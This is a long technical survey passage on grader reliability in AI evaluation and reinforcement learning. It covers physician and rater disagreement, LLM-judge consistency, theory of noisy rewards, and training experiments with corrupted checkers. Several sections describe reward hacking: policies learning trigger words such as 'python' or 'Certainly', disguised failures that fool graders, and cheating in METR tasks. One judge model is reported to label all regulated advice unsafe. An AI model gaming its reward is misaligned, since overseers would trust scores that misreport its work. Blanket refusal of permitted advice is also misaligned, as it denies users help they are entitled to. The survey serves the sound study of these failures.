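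The grader, GPT-4.1, agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. HealthBench measures this agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", each of which combines precision and recall. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against the physicians, who scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's medical summaries, closely reproduced GPT-4.1's score, getting 0.707 on 3,000 cases. These scores don't show that GPT-4.1 is right when physicians disagree. Nearly all cases had exactly two physicians, so most disagreements have no majority to compare the grader with.

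Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for the source of the disagreement. Differences between strict and lenient physicians account for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. The criteria account for 15.8% of the variation in verdicts but no more than 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagree. Most of the variation comes from particular combinations of reply and criterion, and neither the medical specialty nor the wording of the text predicted it well.

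Disagreement was higher when information was missing. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged some of the prompts by type of uncertainty. The disagreement rate was 28.0% where context was missing or the phrasing was ambiguous, 13.4% where the only uncertainty was genuine medical ambiguity, and 13.2% where there was none. Medical ambiguity had no effect, plausibly because physicians who recognise an open medical question can agree that a good reply should say so. Of the benchmark's seven groups of criteria, those about hedging had the lowest disagreement (19.2%) and those about seeking context had the highest (30.0%).

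These results suggest that test writers can reduce disagreement by including more of the patient's situation. The reduction would probably be modest, because the uncertainty tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Slips may explain a good deal of the rest, but no physician graded the same case twice, so nobody can tell how much. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked again at breast biopsies with atypical cells and matched their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

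### Raters who find two answers reasonable

Most rating forms require one answer, even from a rater who thinks that two are reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compare this forced choice with a "response set", in which the rater ticks every answer that could reasonably apply. They model the labels for one item as

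*O* = **F**(**E***θ*)

Here *θ* gives the share of raters who, on a careful reading, would endorse each possible set of answers. The matrix **E** contains the probabilities of careless errors, and **F** contains the probabilities that a rater who endorses a given set picks each answer in it when allowed only one. *O* is the resulting distribution of single answers, which is all that most datasets record. Very different values of *θ* can produce the same *O*.

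For example, suppose that 30 of 100 raters find only "unsafe" reasonable, 30 find only "safe" reasonable and 40 find both reasonable. If three-quarters of the last group choose "safe" when forced to pick one label, "safe" wins by 60 votes to 40, although 70 raters consider "unsafe" reasonable. A model judge might also rate both labels as reasonable but output "unsafe" when forced to pick one. An auditor who has only the forced choices would count that output as an error.

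The effect can change which judge a developer selects. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the paper's final version, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected with forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets, when performance was measured against the response sets. The paper's model of rating also assumes that all raters make mistakes at the same rate, although some are much more careless than others.

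### Datasets that keep the disagreement

Most safety datasets have three to five raters per conversation and publish one label. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues built DICES (*DICES Dataset*, 2023) to preserve differences of opinion. It keeps every vote, along with the rater's age group, gender and race or ethnicity. In its more balanced part, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations, in which other people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. This removed some careless errors, so a larger share of the disagreement among the remaining 104 raters reflects how they read the conversations and what they value.

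Raters in some racial and ethnic groups agreed with each other more than raters in others, but the ranking depended on the statistic. Latine raters agreed the most when measured by inter-rater reliability. White raters agreed the most, and multiracial raters the least, when measured by the share who chose their group's most popular answer. The sample had only 13 multiracial raters and 25 white ones, so these comparisons are weak evidence of what a whole group thinks is safe. Even a real difference between groups could come from how they interpret a question as well as from their values.

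Two later datasets concentrate on disputed prompts. *PluriHarms* (2026) selects prompts that are likely to divide people, which DICES did not do systematically, and records more of the raters' traits. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) has people label prompts that a strong safety classifier had misclassified. For the 225 prompts with at least two raters, kappa was 0.55 when the labels were reduced to harmful or harmless. The researchers deliberately chose borderline cases, so agreement on ordinary prompts is probably higher. Although agreement was moderate, they found that the combined human labels were better for training a safety classifier than the dataset's original labels.

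### Six judges and no answer key

Without human labels, a developer can still test whether judges agree with each other. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test on 356 English prompts. Of these, 300 asked for automated decisions about people or for advice in regulated fields such as finance. The other 56 concerned violence, self-harm, crime and similar topics. GPT-4o-mini wrote the replies, and the researchers machine-translated each prompt and reply into five more languages. Six general-purpose models, including GPT-4o-mini, then answered six yes-or-no questions about each reply.

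The researchers report raw agreement and Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. The table shows the results for English.

| Question about the reply | Regulated advice and decisions: agreement | Alpha | Violence and similar topics: agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
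| Is it safe? | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Is it helpful? | 90.1% | 0.19 | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Does it refuse? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Does it give warnings? | 82.2% | 0.13 | 80.6% | 0.52 |
| Does it explain its decision? | 77.1% | 0.54 | 77.2% | 0.52 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 85.4% | 0.19 | 53.8% | 0.03 |

Raw agreement on helpfulness is almost the same for prompts about violence and prompts about regulated advice, but alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, is four times as high for violence. The judges call nearly everything helpful on regulated advice, so they would often agree by chance.

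One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, probably accounts for much of the low alpha for safety on regulated advice. It called most of these replies unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all. If five judges always answered "safe" and a sixth always answered "unsafe", two-thirds of the pairs of judges would agree, but alpha would be −0.2. The real pattern is less extreme. Haiku's disagreement with the others resembles a difference in values, so adding more judges would not average it away.

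The better results on violence also need caution, because GPT-4o-mini mostly refused those requests or gave standard disclaimers. The judges were largely agreeing about refusals, which is little evidence of how well they would agree on a detailed harmful reply. The pattern recurred across languages, with alpha for safety between 0.42 and 0.61 on violence and slightly below zero on regulated advice. However, the paper gives identical figures for French and Farsi on regulated advice, which is probably a copying error.

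### Consistency is not validity

A judge is consistent if it gives the same verdict when the content stays the same, and valid if its verdict matches the target. Inconsistency is evidence of error. In one case from the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated an English reply safe but its Hindi translation unsafe for lack of warnings, which the English reply also lacked. At least one verdict must be wrong, unless the translation changed the meaning.

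Consistency is weak evidence that a judge is right. As a judge, GPT-4o-mini gave every reply about regulated advice the same safety verdict in all six languages, but a program that always returned that verdict would be just as consistent. GPT-4o-mini had also written the replies, so its verdicts are not an independent check on them.

Even a panel of model judges can be reliable without agreeing with people. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. When they averaged the scores within each panel, both the human and the model panel were highly reliable on every scale. The two panels agreed less with each other, and their agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on 0–10. The study used only 25 items from each of six benchmarks, and the best scale varied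 between benchmarks, so it does not support recommending one scale for every task. It does show that an auditor can make a judge look more or less accurate by changing the scale it uses.

### How a definition moves a result

Raters can still disagree when they accept the same facts about what a model did. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it put GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and at more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR did not consider either figure robust, but the gap between them comes from the scoring rule. Reading the model's work more carefully would not settle which figure to use, because that depends on whether the evaluator wants to know how often the model does the task as intended or how often it gets a passing score by any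 means.

Cut-offs have a similar effect. Online comments are commonly labelled toxic if at least half of the raters call them toxic. A comment that 40% of raters call toxic passes under that rule but would fail with a cut-off of 30%. Guerdan and colleagues describe the cut-off as a policy decision. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark similar to HealthBench, has 30 criteria per case and gives no credit to a reply that meets fewer than ten. Physicians helped calibrate this threshold. If a developer used the score as a reward, a reply that met nine criteria would earn no more than one that met none.

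### What the policy learns from each training target

A developer who trains on disputed outputs has to decide which judgment determines the reward. The options are the majority label, the distribution of labels, separate graders for separate groups, and written rules for raters and graders. For example, suppose raters drawn equally from two groups judge two replies to the same prompt. In the first group, 10% of raters call reply X unsafe, compared with 70% in the second group and 40% overall. In each group, 5% call reply Y unsafe.

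| Training target | Reward for X | Reward for Y | What the policy learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 1 | 1 | To keep objectors below half |
| Distribution: share of raters who say "safe" | 0.60 | 0.95 | To reduce the number of objectors |
| Separate graders for each group | 0.90 and 0.30 | 0.95 and 0.95 | Depends on how the developer combines the scores |
| Written policy | 1 if the rules allow it, otherwise 0 | 1 if the rules allow it, otherwise 0 | To follow the rules as the grader applies them |

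The majority label is the easiest to collect, but if the same 40% of people are outvoted on every question about a topic, their views never affect the reward. The label also doesn't record how close the vote was, so training gives a 51% majority the same weight as a unanimous vote.

Training on the distribution does favour Y. It also gives the policy a finer ranking, as Wei's fifth property requires. But few people will call a refusal unsafe, so this target may teach the policy to refuse too often unless the developer rewards helpfulness separately. The developer also needs many raters per output, or a judge that predicts how they would split. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that averaging a judge's possible verdicts, weighted by the probability it assigns to each, worked better than taking its most likely verdict.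 Those probabilities describe the judge's uncertainty, however, and a judge can be certain about a reply that divides people, so a developer would have to check them against real votes, such as those in DICES.

Separate graders keep the second group's objection visible, but the developer still has to decide what to do with it. Averaging the two scores for X gives 0.60, the same as the distribution does. Taking the lower score gives 0.30 and lets either group nearly veto a reply. The developer could instead reward the policy for suiting each user's group, which would teach it to answer people differently based on known or inferred information about them. Members of a group also disagree with each other, so the original problem remains on a smaller scale for each grader.

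Under a written policy, raters apply a rule, such as one that forbids specific instructions for making a weapon, instead of giving their own opinion. Supporters argue that this makes the task objective, because a rater can be wrong about what the rule requires. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a similar critique of HealthBench by Mutisya and colleagues, who suggest that relying on expert opinion instead of version-controlled clinical guidelines may amplify disagreement. The finding about missing context partly supports this, since some of the disagreement came from details a test writer could have specified.

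The objection is that people who disagreed about the replies will disagree about the policy for the same reasons. Somebody still has to decide, for example, whether a language model may give financial advice. Researchers who favour pluralistic alignment, the approach behind *PluriHarms*, regard such disagreement as a feature of human values that a single standard would hide. Rules also need interpretation, and in Bin Safi's audit, rulings on how to interpret them shifted a grader's non-refusal rate. A policy can also be incomplete. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that a stronger grader did not prevent reward hacking when the rubric omitted important faults.

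Both sides are partly right, because they are mostly talking about different causes of disagreement. A written policy can resolve disputes that come from unclear questions, and it makes raters' mistakes easier to identify. When raters disagree about values, the policy replaces their split judgments with the decision of whoever wrote it. That may be acceptable for training, which needs one reward for each reply, and people can at least challenge a published rule. But a high score then shows that the model follows the developer's rules, and people who reject those rules have no reason to accept it as evidence that the model is safe.

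## Theory of learning from a grader that errs

Suppose a developer has chosen a target that every output either meets or doesn't, but the grader makes mistakes. If those mistakes are random, we can predict their effect on training with a short calculation. The same calculation helps explain why other kinds of mistakes are more dangerous.

### From two error rates to one number

Let *T* be 1 if an output meets the target and 0 if it doesn't. Let α be the false acceptance rate and β the false rejection rate. A good output earns the reward with probability 1 − β, and a bad one earns it with probability α. One formula covers both cases:

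expected reward = α + (1 − α − β)*T* = α + *J* × *T*

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. The usual training recipe then subtracts the group's average reward. If a share *g* of the outputs is good, that average is α + *J* × *g* in expectation, and the subtraction leaves

*J* × (*T* − *g*)

Subtracting the group average removes the constant α and leaves the differences between outputs multiplied by *J*. For example, a grader with α = 0.2 and β = 0.1 has a *J* of 0.7. If half of the outputs in a group are good, a good output receives an average reward of 0.9, a bad one receives 0.2, and the group average is 0.55. The differences from the group average are +0.35 and −0.35, compared with +0.5 and −0.5 for a perfect grader, so the signal is 70% as strong.

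Cai and colleagues also show that subtracting the average preserves the expected direction of the update. It does shrink the update, to 7/8 of its size in a group of eight, because each output contributes to the average it is compared with. The recipe's last step, dividing by the group's standard deviation, makes the effect of noise more complicated than a factor of *J*.

### Three regimes

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what happens when a policy repeats this update many times on one prompt. Their equation describes *p*, the share of the policy's outputs that are bad:

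d*p*/d*t* = −η × (*J*/σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The grader accepts a share *q* = 1 − β − *J* × *p* of outputs, so σ² = *q*(1 − *q*). The factor *p*(1 − *p*) appears twice, once because the policy learns by comparing good outputs with bad ones and so needs some of each, and once because a given change to its parameters moves a probability less when that probability is already close to 0 or 1. With a perfect grader, the policy improves over a hundred times faster on a prompt it fails half of the time than on one it fails 99% of the time.

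Only *J* can change the sign of the right-hand side, which gives three regimes:

- When *J* is above 0, the share of bad outputs falls towards zero.
- When *J* is 0, good and bad outputs earn the same on average, so the policy only drifts with the luck of sampling.
- When *J* is below 0, bad outputs earn more than good ones and eventually take over.

Rad and colleagues summarise the first case as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise slows the policy's learning but doesn't change where it ends up. A simpler scheme shows why this is plausible. Suppose a developer repeatedly trains the policy to imitate those of its outputs that the grader accepts. If α and β are both 25%, a good output is three times as likely to be accepted as a bad one, so each round triples the odds of a good output. A policy that starts at 50% good would reach 75%, then 90%, then 96%. A bad output accepted by mistake in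 one round still has only a 25% chance of being accepted in the next.

The equation holds in much the same form when there are several ways of being right or wrong. Rad and colleagues find that when *J* is above zero, the correct method that was most common at the start displaces the other correct ones, so correct solutions become less varied even as accuracy rises. The bad outputs, meanwhile, spread evenly over the remaining ways of failing.

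### How much slower?

Rad and colleagues say that training with a grader whose *J* is 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one, though the formula they print beside this example has 1/*J* where the example requires *J*. Their estimate leaves out σ, and solving the full equation gives a larger delay. With α and β both at 25%, cutting bad outputs from 50% to 10% takes about 2.4 times as long as with a perfect grader, and cutting them to 1% takes nearly five times as long.

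The extra delay comes from false rejections. When almost every output is good, a perfect grader gives almost identical rewards, so dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the penalty for a rare failure. False rejections keep the standard deviation large, so the penalty is no longer magnified. In the long run, the share of bad outputs shrinks as 1/*t* with any false rejections and as 1/*t*² without them.

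Whether false rejections or false acceptances slow learning more depends on how many of the policy's outputs are bad. Take two graders with a *J* of 0.3, one that only makes false rejections (70% of good outputs) and one that only makes false acceptances (70% of bad ones). When 90% of the policy's outputs are bad, the equation predicts that the policy learns 2.6 times as fast from the first grader as from the second. When only 10% are bad, it predicts that the policy learns 2.6 times as fast from the second. With groups of eight outputs, the real difference would be smaller, because the grader that gives faster learning would assign eight identical rewards to about 78% of groups, and the policy would learn nothing from those groups.

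In Rad and colleagues' own coding experiment, false acceptances did more damage than false rejections at equal *J*. They take this as support for their long-run rates, but under those rates the grader that never rejects a good output does better. Their starting model failed most of the problems, so the early part of the equation explains the result better.

### Conditions for reaching the same end point

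Many training recipes include a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for drifting from the starting model. Rad and colleagues show that with this penalty the policy settles at a balance between the reward and the pull of the starting model, and that the balance depends on *J*. Grader noise therefore changes where training ends as well as how fast it proceeds. Suppose half of the outputs are bad at the start, and the developer sets the penalty so that training with a perfect grader ends with 7% bad. By Rad and colleagues' equation, a grader with both error rates at 25% would leave about 18% bad under the same penalty, however long training went on.

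Even without the penalty, the result that noise changes how fast a policy learns but not where it ends up applies only to unlimited training. If a developer trains for a fixed number of steps, a noisier grader will slow learning and produce a worse policy.

The policy must also produce some good outputs at the start. If *p* is exactly 1, there are no good outputs to reinforce and *p* stays at 1. A policy that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts can learn in principle, but fewer than 1% of its groups of eight would contain a success. If the grader wrongly accepts 5% of bad outputs, it would reward about 50 bad outputs in every 1,000 attempts and at most one good one. *J* can still be above 0.9, so the average update points the right way, but distinguishing that average from noise would take a very large number of samples. This is a practical problem for research tasks, where good outputs are rare.

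The equation applies to one prompt at a time, so a grader can have a high *J* over a whole dataset but a negative *J* on some prompts. On the K2-Horizon tasks where the grader shared the reference solution's mistake, for example, β is 1 and *J* equals −α, which is negative if the policy can produce a wrong answer that passes. Training on those prompts would teach the policy the mistake. Learning from other prompts might counteract this, but the equation doesn't model that effect.

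### J for some real graders

Cai and colleagues ran two graders on a model's answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The rule-based checker made 52 false rejections (10.4%) and no false acceptances. The model judge made 81 false rejections (16.2%) and 168 false acceptances (33.6%). These percentages are shares of all 500 answers, whereas the false acceptance rate is a share of the wrong answers only and the false rejection rate is a share of the correct ones. Substituting the percentages for α and β would therefore give incorrect values of *J*, 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the judge.

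If *c* is the share of answers that were correct, the judge's index is

*J* = 1 − 0.162/*c* − 0.336/(1 − *c*)

Cai and colleagues don't give *c* for this test, but elsewhere they report that the same model gets 52% on MATH-500. At that value, *J* is about 0.80 for the rule checker and slightly below zero for the judge. The judge was right on 251 of 500 answers, but no value of *c* puts its *J* above 0.035, so it was close to useless as a source of reward for this model. A *J* of 0.50 would only have slowed learning.

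Some published error rates have the right denominators. Gupta and Joshi report that one mathematics reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, for a *J* of 0.59. The wrong answers in the test set were artificially corrupted, so they may be easier to catch than a policy's natural mistakes.

For the safety judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, *J* on disputed replies is 0.14 or 0.06, depending on which of the paper's two average accuracies (57% or 53%) is right. For the HarmBench classifier on plain requests to Llama-3.1-8B, *J* is −0.10. If that figure is not due to sampling error, training a policy on this classifier's rewards for such replies would make it more harmful. *J* would be higher over all replies, not just disputed ones.

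### Why a small J needs so many samples

The equation uses the exact average rewards for good and bad outputs, but a real training run estimates them from samples. A standard statistical approximation, separate from Rad and colleagues' analysis, shows how much this sampling error hurts training.

Suppose the grader scores *n* good outputs and *n* bad ones. The expected gap between their average rewards is *J*. Each reward is 0 or 1, so its variance is at most 0.25, and the standard error of the gap is at most √(0.5/*n*). For the gap to be twice its standard error,

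*n* = 2/*J*²

Halving *J* therefore quadruples the number of samples. The table applies the formula to the graders above.

| Grader and outputs | *J* | Outputs of each kind needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rule checker on MATH-500, if 52% of answers are correct | 0.80 | about 3 |
| AceMath-7B-RM on its test set | 0.59 | about 6 |
| Safety judges on disputed replies, at 57% accuracy | 0.14 | about 100 |
| Safety judges on disputed replies, at 53% accuracy | 0.06 | about 560 |
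| Model judge on MATH-500, at the most favourable *c* | 0.035 | about 1,600 |

The approximation is crude for the first two rows, where *n* is tiny, but the differences further down are too large for this to matter. With a rule checker, a group of eight outputs is often enough to tell good from bad. With a safety judge that is 53% accurate, the comparison within any one group is almost entirely noise. Training can still make progress by accumulating a little evidence from each of many groups, but the developer has to pay for all the samples in them.

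A judge with 53% accuracy requires more than five times as many samples as one with 57% accuracy, although the four-point difference looks minor in an audit. This estimate assumes that errors are independent, but these judges were consistently wrong about some requests.

### Errors that depend on the output

Everything so far assumes that the grader is equally likely to accept any bad output. Suppose a policy's outputs are 50% good, 45% obviously bad and 5% bad but disguised. The grader accepts 90% of the good outputs, 1% of the obviously bad ones and 95% of the disguised ones. Its overall false acceptance rate is 10.4%, so *J* is 0.80, and an auditor would probably approve the grader.

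Training first removes the obvious failures, and accuracy rises. The bad outputs that remain are disguised failures, which receive more reward on average than good outputs. The false acceptance rate is now 95% and *J* is −0.05, although the grader has not changed. An audit at the start of training could not have revealed this unless it measured the 5% separately.

In the general form given by Cai and colleagues, errors that depend on the output add a term to the expected update, the covariance between the grader's errors and the direction in which each output pushes the policy. This covariance is zero for random errors but not for a grader that over-rewards a certain phrase, because the outputs that get undeserved rewards all push the policy towards that phrase. They suggest checking whether superficial features, such as style, predict the grader's verdicts. Their method corrects the update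 using estimated error rates, but it treats those rates as averages and doesn't eliminate the covariance term.

A full theory would say how quickly a policy finds a grader error it can exploit, and when it stops short of finding one. Gupta and Joshi say the largest gap in the field is that the analysis of random errors has no counterpart for exploitable errors under the group-based recipe. Older work on corrupted rewards offers a pessimistic starting point, showing that a few corrupted states can be enough to produce almost the worst possible result.

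### Error rates that change during training

The disguised failures changed *J* because the mix of outputs changed. Better policies may also write mistakes that are harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a model-based checker that worked without reference answers. Its chance of catching a wrong answer fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as stronger models wrote the answers. If it accepted 90% of correct answers throughout, its *J* would have fallen from 0.58 to 0.07. The study compared different models rather than following one policy through training, so it is only indirect evidence about what happens during a run.

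Rad and colleagues' equation also works when the grader's error rates change during training, because the current *J* determines the direction of learning at each moment. But a positive *J* at the start then doesn't guarantee the final outcome, which depends on whether *J* stays positive throughout training. They kept the error rates fixed in their experiments.

### An accurate grader that teaches slowly

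Learning from a grader that gives a score instead of a pass or fail can be slow even when the grader makes no errors. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) analyses reward models of the kind that developers fit to human preferences. It proves that learning is slow if the reward model gives a policy's outputs nearly the same score, however accurate it is. Accuracy here means ranking outputs correctly, regardless of how far apart their scores are. For example, a reward model that gives every good output 0.501 and every bad one 0.499 ranks them perfectly but barely changes the policy.

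Dividing by the group's standard deviation would magnify that 0.002 gap, but it would also magnify any noise of similar size in the scores.

Reward variance is measured over the policy's own outputs, so it depends on the policy as well as the reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* concludes that a more accurate reward model can be less effective for training, and that a reward model that works well for one policy can work poorly for another. Benchmarks that rank reward models by accuracy alone can therefore mislead developers choosing one for training. The result agrees with Rad and colleagues' equation, in which learning is slow even with a perfect grader when almost all outputs are bad.

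### Delay

The variable *t* in the equation counts training steps, not days. The theory also assumes that the current policy wrote the outputs being graded. Both simplifications are harmless when a grade takes a second, but not when it takes a year. Rad and colleagues trained for 1,410 steps, which would take 1,410 years if each step had to wait a year for its grades.

A developer could collect many outputs at once, wait for the outcomes and then train on all of them. The rewards would be trustworthy, but they would apply only to the old policy's outputs. After the first few updates, the new policy would produce different outputs, and nobody would know how those turned out for another year.

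Using a model judge to grade forecasts early avoids the wait for outcomes but changes the kind of error in the grades. Luck in a forecast's outcome is close to random error, for which the theory is reassuring. A judge's mistakes can depend on the forecast's style and argument, and the theory offers no such reassurance about errors of that kind.

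## Training experiments with errors added on purpose

The theory predicts that random errors mostly slow a policy's learning, while errors that the policy can learn to trigger may ruin it. To test this, researchers take a task with a reliable checker, such as arithmetic, and corrupt the checker's verdicts according to a rule they choose. They train one policy on the corrupted verdicts and another on the clean ones, then score both with the clean checker. Because they know every error they added, they can attribute a gap between the two policies to those errors. This is much harder with a natural grader, whose mistakes nobody has fully listed.

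### Random errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on 374 short Python problems. Each problem has three unit tests, and the reward is the share that a program passes. Each time a problem came up, the model wrote 16 programs. The researchers then made a new random draw and, with a set probability, inverted every test result for the whole group, so that passes became fails and fails became passes.

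On 90 held-out problems, the model scored 0.487 before training and 0.890 after clean training. Inverting up to 20% of groups lowered the score by less than 1 percentage point, 25% by 1.4 points and 30% by 2.0 points. The best score in each run fell by an average of about 8 points at 40% and 30 points at 50%. The paper's title is stronger than its data justify. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and the researchers do not claim to have found a safe error rate.

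Inverting a group's rewards flips the sign of its advantages without changing their size. When 20% of groups are inverted, 80% push the policy in the right direction and 20% push it the opposite way, so on average 60% of the clean signal remains, which matches the value of *J*.

Errors at the same rate did more harm when they differed from program to program. At a rate of 10%, errors shared by a whole group lowered the best score by 0.5 to 1.4 points across two models, while errors in individual programs or single test results lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6 points. If only one program in a group of 16 passes every test and each result has a 10% chance of being inverted, one or two of the failures will typically earn full reward alongside the correct program. If the errors affect whole groups instead, nine groups in ten have no errors. Most of these comparisons used only one or two runs.

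The researchers also varied the rates of false acceptance and false rejection separately, in a grid of 25 combinations from 5% to 50%. Only the four combinations with both rates at 40% or more scored below 0.86. The grid cannot show which kind of error does more harm, because the researchers applied each kind to a whole group at once. Either kind gives all 16 programs in the group the same reward (0 for false rejection, 1 for false acceptance), so the policy learns nothing about correctness from that group. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper as advising developers to prioritise precision, apparently from an earlier version, since the current one says the grid supports no such preference. Rad and colleagues' coding experiment provides better evidence about which kind does more harm. With *J* at 0.3, their policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances,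 compared with 20.8 after clean training.

Tolerance for noise also depends on the model. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) inverted the rewards for a share of mathematics questions. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when rewards were inverted for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. At 50%, where *J* is 0, training failed, as the theory predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where *J* is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

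*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) trained models under random errors with a KL penalty. In theory, this combination makes the final policy worse as well as slowing training. Gupta and Joshi report that the losses in these experiments ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending strongly on the model. Part of the loss may be due to training without clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far one update can change the probability of a token (a word or part of a word). When the researchers restored clipping in a short test, the score under noise rose by about 6 points.

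Noise can also lower a model's scores on other tasks, which testing only on the training task would not reveal. Gupta and Joshi report that a Llama model Cai and colleagues trained on noisy mathematics rewards dropped from 73.9 to 43.9 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

### Errors tied to a feature of the answer

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They chose the difficulty so that both of their main models started at roughly 20% correct and reached about 90% when trained with a checker that had no added errors. Each run lasted 500 steps, with 256 answers per step. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 new questions.

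| What the checker did in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Made no errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepted a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejected a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejected correct answers in a common LaTeX format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepted wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepted any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
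| Accepted any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors lowered Qwen's score by at most a few points. They lowered OLMo's more, by up to 13.5 points, so the "delay" in the paper's title can still leave a model clearly worse when training stops at a fixed step. The false acceptances tied to a feature of the answer harmed both models far more.

When the trigger was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with that word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. Learning stalled once nearly every answer contained the word and so earned a reward of 1. When the trigger was "python", the policy began to write Python code and then put an arbitrary number in the answer box. In one example it answered −33.054 to a sum that comes to 79.637. The policy had adopted a whole way of answering that went with the word, rather than just inserting the word into its usual working, and the resulting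 answers were nearly always wrong.

The runs with a numerical tolerance show why a checker's overall error rate is a poor guide to how well it trains a policy. By about step 50, almost all the policy's wrong answers were close enough to pass, and progress stalled. The researchers then changed the checker to accept near misses only above the right answer, or only below it. This checker accepts fewer wrong answers from the same set, yet it trained worse policies, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that it pushes the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate, whereas accepting near misses on both sides leaves the policy roughly centred on the truth.

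False rejections were much less harmful, even in an extreme case. One checker rejected every correct answer in English, so at the start it rejected almost everything. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo learned to use repetitive English words, which confused the language detector and let its correct answers through. Both models needed extra time, but they could still earn a reward only by answering correctly.

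These patterns held up fairly well when the researchers repeated the main experiments with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

### Why one trigger ruins training and another doesn't

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between triggers with two measurements on the starting model. One is how often a phrase appears in its answers. The other is the phrase's conditional advantage:

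*C*(*t*) = the average clean advantage of the answers that contain phrase *t*

A positive value means that answers with the phrase tend to be better than other answers to the same question. The researchers trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. The table shows four of the phrases.

| Trigger | Share of starting answers | Conditional advantage | Final share correct |
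|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The phrases with a positive conditional advantage tend to appear with sound working, so the policy learned both together and then stalled. The other two phrases are almost equally associated with bad answers, but at the start "reason step by" had a frequency of 13% and "Let me verify" only 6%. With "reason step by", the policy ended up repeating the prompt endlessly and never answering. "Let me verify" was rare enough for the policy to learn correct arithmetic without it. A developer would struggle to predict such different results from these frequencies, even with a clean checker to calculate the conditional advantage.

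When the "python" error fired only half of the time, training came close to the clean result, with a slight delay. At 80%, the Qwen policy began to collapse, then started to recover after about 100 steps, but did not catch up within the run.

Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that is too low. That can't be the full explanation, because the clean checker determines the conditional advantage, so it doesn't change with how often the error fires. The average rewards suggest a simpler explanation. If the error always fires, a wrong answer containing "python" gets a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer, so the reward doesn't favor correct answers. If it fires half of the time, the wrong answer gets 0.5 on average. That is more than the other answers average early on, when only a fifth of them are correct, but less than they average once more than half are. If it fires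 80% of the time, the wrong answer stays ahead for longer, which fits the late recovery.

An error can also be harmless to one policy but badly damage another. When the researchers started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, the model never wrote "python" and so never triggered that error. But accepting near misses made this model collapse at most tolerances, while the two main models only stalled. The researchers think this happened because the model could already get close to the right answer, so rewarding near misses did little to make its answers more exact.

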